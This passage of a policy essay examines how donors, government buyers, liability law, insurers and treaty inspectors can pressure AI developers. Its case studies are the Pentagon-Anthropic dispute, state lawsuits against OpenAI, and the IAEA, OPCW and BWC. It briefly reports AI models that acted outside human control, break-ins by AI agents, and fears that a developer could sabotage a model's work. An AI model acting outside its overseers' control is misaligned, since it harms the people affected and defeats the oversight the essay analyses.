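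But donors cannot decide when a developer releases a model. Open Philanthropy came closest in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit that needed donations. It promised $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a $30 million grant no longer mattered much. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, a year before the company released ChatGPT. Tallinn had even less success as an investor. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and signed the 2023 pause letter, but Anthropic did not pause.

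A field with few funders is also vulnerable when one of them fails. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $160 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes by September 2022. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, some grant holders never received their promised grants, and others faced demands to return money they had already spent.

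Even a stable funder can narrow a field, because scientists may have nowhere else to apply if its staff doubt a line of research. Scientists may also hesitate to criticise the funder in public. Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two main private funders of independent work on AI safety, both invested in Anthropic, one of the companies under study. This doesn't show that either has influenced a result, but it makes it harder for evaluators to demonstrate their independence.

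New money may make this worse. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion, without a timetable, to medical research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Even a tenth of that would be far larger than any grant mentioned above if it went to AI safety. But the foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it would have less to give if an evaluator it paid for discovered something that ruined the company.

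### Buying with conditions

A government that buys a product can write safety requirements into the contract. It can then test what it receives, withhold payment, cancel the contract or exclude the supplier from future ones. In the mid-1980s, while American carmakers were resisting a rule on airbags, the federal purchasing agency ordered 5,000 Ford cars with driver-side airbags. The order gave Ford a buyer for a safety device it had been reluctant to sell, and federal employees tried out the airbags on the road.

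Buyers can also use contracts to remove a supplier's restrictions. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human intervention.

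That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

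Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

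The contract itself gave the department little leverage, because the full $200 million was worth less than four days of Anthropic's sales. The growth figures that Fortune reported from the company's securities filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $52 million a day. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far more serious. The company told the court that losing business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

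Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic a threat, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a possible contract.

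### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The law also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

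The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a case about the second law. By two votes to one, it upheld the designation and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work, but did not revive the wider measures that Lin had blocked.

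The judges differed over how much proof the government needed. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was running it, and that the department tested each new version. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them technically. The appeals court was more willing to defer to the department's fears about future models. Those fears are reasonable in principle, because tests can miss a hidden fault, but they apply to every AI supplier.

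On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the pressure achieved

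The Pentagon never got Anthropic to change its terms, but it found other suppliers. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report that the department had stopped using Claude by early October, later than its August target because the model was built into so many systems. Meanwhile, it had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Palantir, a large defence contractor, as saying that the change had no operational impact. He had a reason to reassure the Pentagon, because Palantir's military software had run on Claude.

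Anthropic as a supplier and the Pentagon as a customer had weak leverage over each other because each could replace the other. Anthropic kept its own models out of the two uses, but it could not stop the department from pursuing them with another supplier's models.

The department used its leverage over Anthropic to remove limits that the company had set for safety reasons, which is hard to call mitigation. AFPI, a Trump-aligned think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A model that refused an order in battle could get soldiers killed, but the department could have avoided that danger by ending the contract, as Amodei had offered, without trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

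The dispute may matter most to companies outside it. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer with fewer private customers than Anthropic would find it much harder to keep a safety limit that the Pentagon wanted removed.

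## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It allows people injured by a product to sue the developer even if they did not buy it and so could not have cancelled an order over safety concerns. Liability creates leverage even before anyone is hurt, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It also lets the developer choose the precautions, and the developer usually knows its product better than an inspector does.

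Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the US judge Learned Hand treated an owner as careless for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### When liability deters too little

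Liability gives a developer enough reason to be careful only if victims can prove who caused the harm, damages match the harm, and the developer can pay those damages. After a very large accident, the developer may be unable to pay.

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes an accident costing $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. On average it would prevent

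0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

of harm a year, more than twice its cost. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it owns, so the safeguard saves it only

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

a year, and it does without the safeguard. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving that the model was to blame, the saving would fall to $25 million.

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed companies' inability to pay for all the harm they cause, which he called the "judgment proof problem". Companies can deliberately worsen this problem by moving dangerous work into small subsidiaries with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

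The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion. Florida's lawsuit puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, and fear of losing that value should make its shareholders careful. But much of that value is expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out before victims collected anything. A small company that publishes an open-weight model may have almost nothing to lose.

Even for common accidents, the evidence that liability prevents harm is mixed. Some US states adopted "no-fault" rules that made it harder to sue careless drivers. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that these rules increased road deaths by about 6%, but a 2001 RAND study by David Loughran found no significant effect on accidents. These findings may not apply to companies, since careless drivers also risk their own lives.

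### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. Florida wants damages, a permanent ban on the practices it considers unlawful, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law.

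The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The complaint says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If the court found one violation for each of 50,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. One for each of a million misled users would raise it to $10 billion, though neither amount measures the harm that ChatGPT did.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safeguards, and to keep minors off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Such an order could prevent harm directly, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards were good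 enough, which is usually a specialist regulator's job.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

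Suing over false advertising avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. A state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida also claims negligence and defective design, which do require proof that the product caused harm.

OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) says that all the allegations may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

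Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October, seeking independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. This gives OpenAI a reason to question the motive for the lawsuit, though it doesn't make the claims false.

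California followed on 16 November by suing OpenAI over models that had acted outside human control. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes it as a public nuisance case, meaning that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the community as a whole. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California's frontier AI law may not cover the July break-ins, so older, more general law gives the state another way to act.

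None of these state cases has reached trial, but a settlement could still change OpenAI's products. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

A lawsuit may also have an effect long before a verdict. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced that it would introduce parental controls. The bad publicity alone might have prompted this, but the lawsuit caused much of that publicity.

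### Whether software is a product

Relatives of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and therefore cannot be a defective product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says that it could not have known the gunman's plans (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow disputes another of OpenAI's defences, that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

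US product liability is mostly state law, which developed around physical goods. It covers manufacturing faults, unsafe designs and missing warnings. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the contents of an encyclopedia of mushrooms, although two readers who relied on the book had needed liver transplants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so a company hacked by a rogue AI agent might need a different legal claim.

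The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant's account is likely to be true.

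These rules make it easier to prove what went wrong, and the directive no longer lets countries cap total damages. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury, property damage and lost data, and it exempts free software developed outside a business. The directive does not require developers to have enough money or insurance to pay claims.

### What insurers do about AI

An insurer can charge a careless company more, require safeguards, inspect the business or refuse to cover it. If the insurer does none of these, insurance can make accidents more likely, because the company no longer pays for its own mistakes.

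Many insurers have started to exclude AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies without cover for AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Some insurers sell dedicated AI policies. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has covered AI that performs worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a similar policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, wrote a safety standard for AI agents and links its cover to an audit against that standard. This gives companies a financial reason to pass the audit, though the start-up also profits if more companies adopt its standard.

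The market is still small. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that annual premiums for AI insurance would reach about $4.7 billion by 2032, after growing by around 80% a year. If that growth began in 2024, the starting point was

$4.7 billion ÷ 1.8⁸ ≈ $43 million

Premiums for cyber insurance were about $15 billion that year. Frontier developers can buy only limited cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion accident.

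Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 warehouses because few of them burn down in the same year. If 10,000 companies use the same AI model, a single fault could affect all of them on the same day.

### Insurers as private regulators

The best evidence that insurers can make companies safer comes from petrol stations. US law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds that charged safe and dangerous sites the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old or badly equipped tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of records from individual sites and found in 2011 that the change had reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. Insurers could do this because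 leaks were common and a tank's age and equipment were easy to check.

Insurers that cover company directors pay when shareholders sue managers for misconduct, so they have a clear interest in how customers run their businesses. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor or improve their customers' management. Competition helps to explain this, because a demanding insurer can lose customers to one that asks fewer questions.

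Cyber insurance, the closest comparison to insurance for AI, has had mixed results. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that such policies had not yet improved security as much as their supporters had hoped. Many insurers did begin requiring customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, but only after a surge in ransomware claims caused large losses that showed them what to require.

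### Nuclear power

In 1957 the United States capped nuclear operators' liability because private companies would not build reactors without a limit. The operator of each large reactor must now buy $500 million of cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns. With about 95 reactors, the total is

$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion

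US nuclear operators owe nothing beyond the legal limit on their liability. If damages exceeded it, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and claims have never reached the limit.

The liability cap weakens each operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents, but sharing the bill for an accident gives operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. The industry's own property insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The government regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so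 not all of this decline can be attributed to the insurers and the institute.

Japan set no cap on nuclear operators' liability but required them to have only 120 billion yen of cover per site. By 2023 the government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, 195 times the required cover. The operator, Tepco, could not pay despite its unlimited liability, and the state took control of the company in 2012 and advanced the money for compensation.

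A similar pool for AI would raise the amount available to victims. If six developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion after any accident, the pool could provide up to $30 billion, less than a third of the cost in the $100 billion example. The developers would also have to let rivals or a shared inspector examine their laboratories.

### Catastrophes without a claims record

Fuel leaks happen often, can usually be traced to an owner and cost an amount that an insurer can pay. A pandemic that an attacker started with help from AI might happen only once and cost more than everything the developers own, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. An insurer would have no earlier claims to base a price on, and the prospect of being sued afterwards would do little to make a developer more careful.

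The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a weakness causes 50 accidents costing $100 million each for every $100 billion disaster, adding $2 billion to the damages for each accident would make the developer pay for the disaster in advance. But the extra damages would be 20 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the harm. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and the proposal would not help if the disaster came first.

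## International organisations

When a government develops a dangerous technology itself, other governments have to apply the pressure, often through an organisation they created by treaty. Courts and insurers have little hold over such a government, because foreign courts usually refuse to hear claims about another state's weapons programme and no insurer can demand safer practice from an army.

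An international organisation has little leverage over a state that never joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Most countries gave up the right to such weapons under the treaty. International inspectors visit only the sites that the three governments offer. The UN Security Council made Iraq accept weapons inspectors in 1991, but only after a military coalition had defeated the country.

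A state that joins a treaty may give other members the right to inspect its sites, publish what they find, suspend its vote and report it to the Security Council. North Korea, however, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The three main weapons treaties give very different rights:

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
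| Organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None, only a support unit |
| Main duty | Declare nuclear material and keep it out of weapons | Declare and destroy all chemical weapons | Never develop, make or stockpile biological weapons |
| Right of inspection | Routine visits, and wider access in states that accept it | Routine visits, and challenge inspections anywhere | None |
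| Staff and yearly budget | About 2,500; over €400 million, much of it for other work | About 500; roughly €85 million | Four; about $2 million |
| Response to a breach | Loss of benefits; report to the Security Council | Loss of rights; report to the Security Council | Complaint by a member to the Security Council |

### How nuclear inspections work

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 both to promote nuclear power and to police it. Many countries gained by accepting inspections, because they could get help with reactors and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs.

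Each country declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, attach seals and cameras, and compare the results with the operator's records. For each facility they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a plant's records of nuclear material with measurements of what is there, and the difference should be close to zero. The agency's threshold for concern is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Accounting alone cannot reach that precision at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten times the threshold, so inspectors there also depend on cameras and frequent checks.

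Accounting also misses material that nobody has declared. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings near those that inspectors visited. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement now in force in more than 140 states. These states must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A few microscopic particles can show that somebody enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

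If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board of 35 governments can demand a remedy, cut off technical help and report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### Iran

Inspectors have been fairly good at finding out what Iran was doing. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and dust samples the IAEA took there the next year contained highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran did not, passed a series of sanctions.

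In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. American and European sanctions on its banks and oil sales had probably hurt it more than the UN's, so the IAEA's referral only partly explains the agreement. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

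Inspectors found uranium traces at several sites that Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

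The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Using its threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235, this is enough for about

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs

Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further, to about 90%, which is a short technical step. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments' complaint that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half. Even if inspectors return, they will have to work out whether anyone removed material in the meantime.

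Inspectors' access in Iran has shrunk since the first strikes. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors were back at many undamaged sites. But a new war began in February 2026, and IAEA (2026) reported that all inspections then stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power station around the start of June. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not entered any of the bombed sites.

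Diplomatic support for pressing Iran has grown on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A resolution in November 2025 got 19 votes (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), and another in June 2026 got 21 (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it, and ABC News considers new penalties unlikely because both countries can veto them (*UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The UN's earlier sanctions had already returned in 2025, so Iran also had less to lose from being reported.

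Complying has also become riskier for Iran. Its government blames the attacks for inspectors' loss of access. In November it told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, and it asked for assurances that nobody would misuse information about the facilities. The fear is plausible, since if inspectors located the missing uranium, an enemy could learn where to strike. But Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding the uranium, and Western governments point out that the agency sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

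The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which inspectors had no power to do. The strikes also ended the monitoring that other governments had relied on to know how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Iran's president said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran is now using inspectors' access as leverage over the governments that want it.

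### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched as they destroyed all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than a decade after the convention's final deadline. In *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, Roper welcomed the result on Britain's behalf. The result covers only the weapons that governments declared.

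The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections to look for weapons that a government hides. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The team may then have to wait up to 108 hours to enter the site, though it can start watching the exits sooner. That state can cover secret equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive.

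No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in the almost 30 years since the treaty took effect. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and inspectors may need up to five days to gain access, which may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. If they then found nothing, a guilty government could present the result as proof of innocence. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is unlikely to deter a determined government much when no member has ever used the right.

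Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which a joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) helped to remove by June 2014. More than thirty countries and the EU paid into the mission's fund, according to Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time. Syria gave up these chemicals because of the American threat and pressure from its ally Russia, and inspectors made it possible to check the result.

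The Syrian government had not declared its full chemical weapons programme. Its forces used chlorine repeatedly, and a sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. When joint UN and OPCW investigators blamed Syria, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members got round the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation name attackers itself. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* discusses this power to penalise a member.

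President Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting for survival and had little reason to care about an OPCW vote in The Hague. It never fully declared its chemical weapons, and cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. OPCW members restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). The destruction of the first chemical missile followed in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

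### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. Members promise to submit yearly reports about high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but only a little over half do so. A four-person support unit in Geneva collects the reports but has no authority to check them.

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention's other members had no right to visit the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

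Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from relevant laboratories, random visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and trade secrets. The first objection was reasonable, because a laboratory can quickly destroy a culture and claim that its equipment is for vaccines. But random visits would have forced a secret programme to keep its staff, animals and production tanks hidden all the time.

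A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, offering little evidence. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

A working group has been trying since 2023 to agree on ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made progress in August on a body to follow scientific developments, but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials. It had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Any one government can block the recommendations because the group decides by consensus.

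### What inspectors can count

The IAEA can state the size of Iran's missing uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram because uranium is scarce, hard to enrich and easy to identify by its radiation, and any theft leaves a measurable shortfall. Chemical weapons are harder to track because many of their ingredients have civilian uses, but an army needs tonnes of them, and factories that make that much are hard to hide.

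Weighing stocks of bacteria is nearly useless to inspectors because bacteria multiply. With enough nutrients, a microbe that divides every 30 minutes doubles 40 times in 20 hours, turning one cell into about a trillion, or roughly a gram. A scientist could remove a few cells without changing the recorded stock. The same fermentation tank can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors may have to judge the purpose of the work from records and interviews.

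Software is even easier to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take about 13 minutes to send abroad over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Because copying leaves the original in place, an inspector who counted every authorised copy could not rule out unauthorised ones.

### AI agreements without inspectors

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan, but not China. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had ratified it by the summer of 2025.

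Governments that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, let people challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and set up independent oversight at home. These duties cover the use of AI by public bodies and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take its own measures. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research before release, and governments can exempt national security work.

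Members will report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties. It could help a person harmed by an automated welfare decision, especially where national courts enforce treaties, but it would do much less to stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers discuss civilian AI there, and the chairs publish a summary. The forum gives countries without a frontier developer a place to raise their concerns, but nobody has to act on them.

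### Could inspectors police AI?

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need oversight by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, able to inspect systems and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. A UN advisory body considered it in 2024 but did not recommend creating an agency yet.

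Supporters can concede that nobody can count copies of a model and propose counting the equipment that trains it instead. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. A good chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 100 days contain about 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The run would then need

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

These chips would use about 430 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, which is as much as some 350,000 American homes use. Satellites can see a data centre of that size and its cooling equipment. Very few companies can make the chips, so an agency could record each one at the factory and later check that it was where its owner said, much as the IAEA does with uranium.

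Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would also log the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check the log. They would need to examine only a few chips. If a tenth of the chips at a site were working on a secret run, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. Engineers would have to build these tools and show that a government could not tamper with them.

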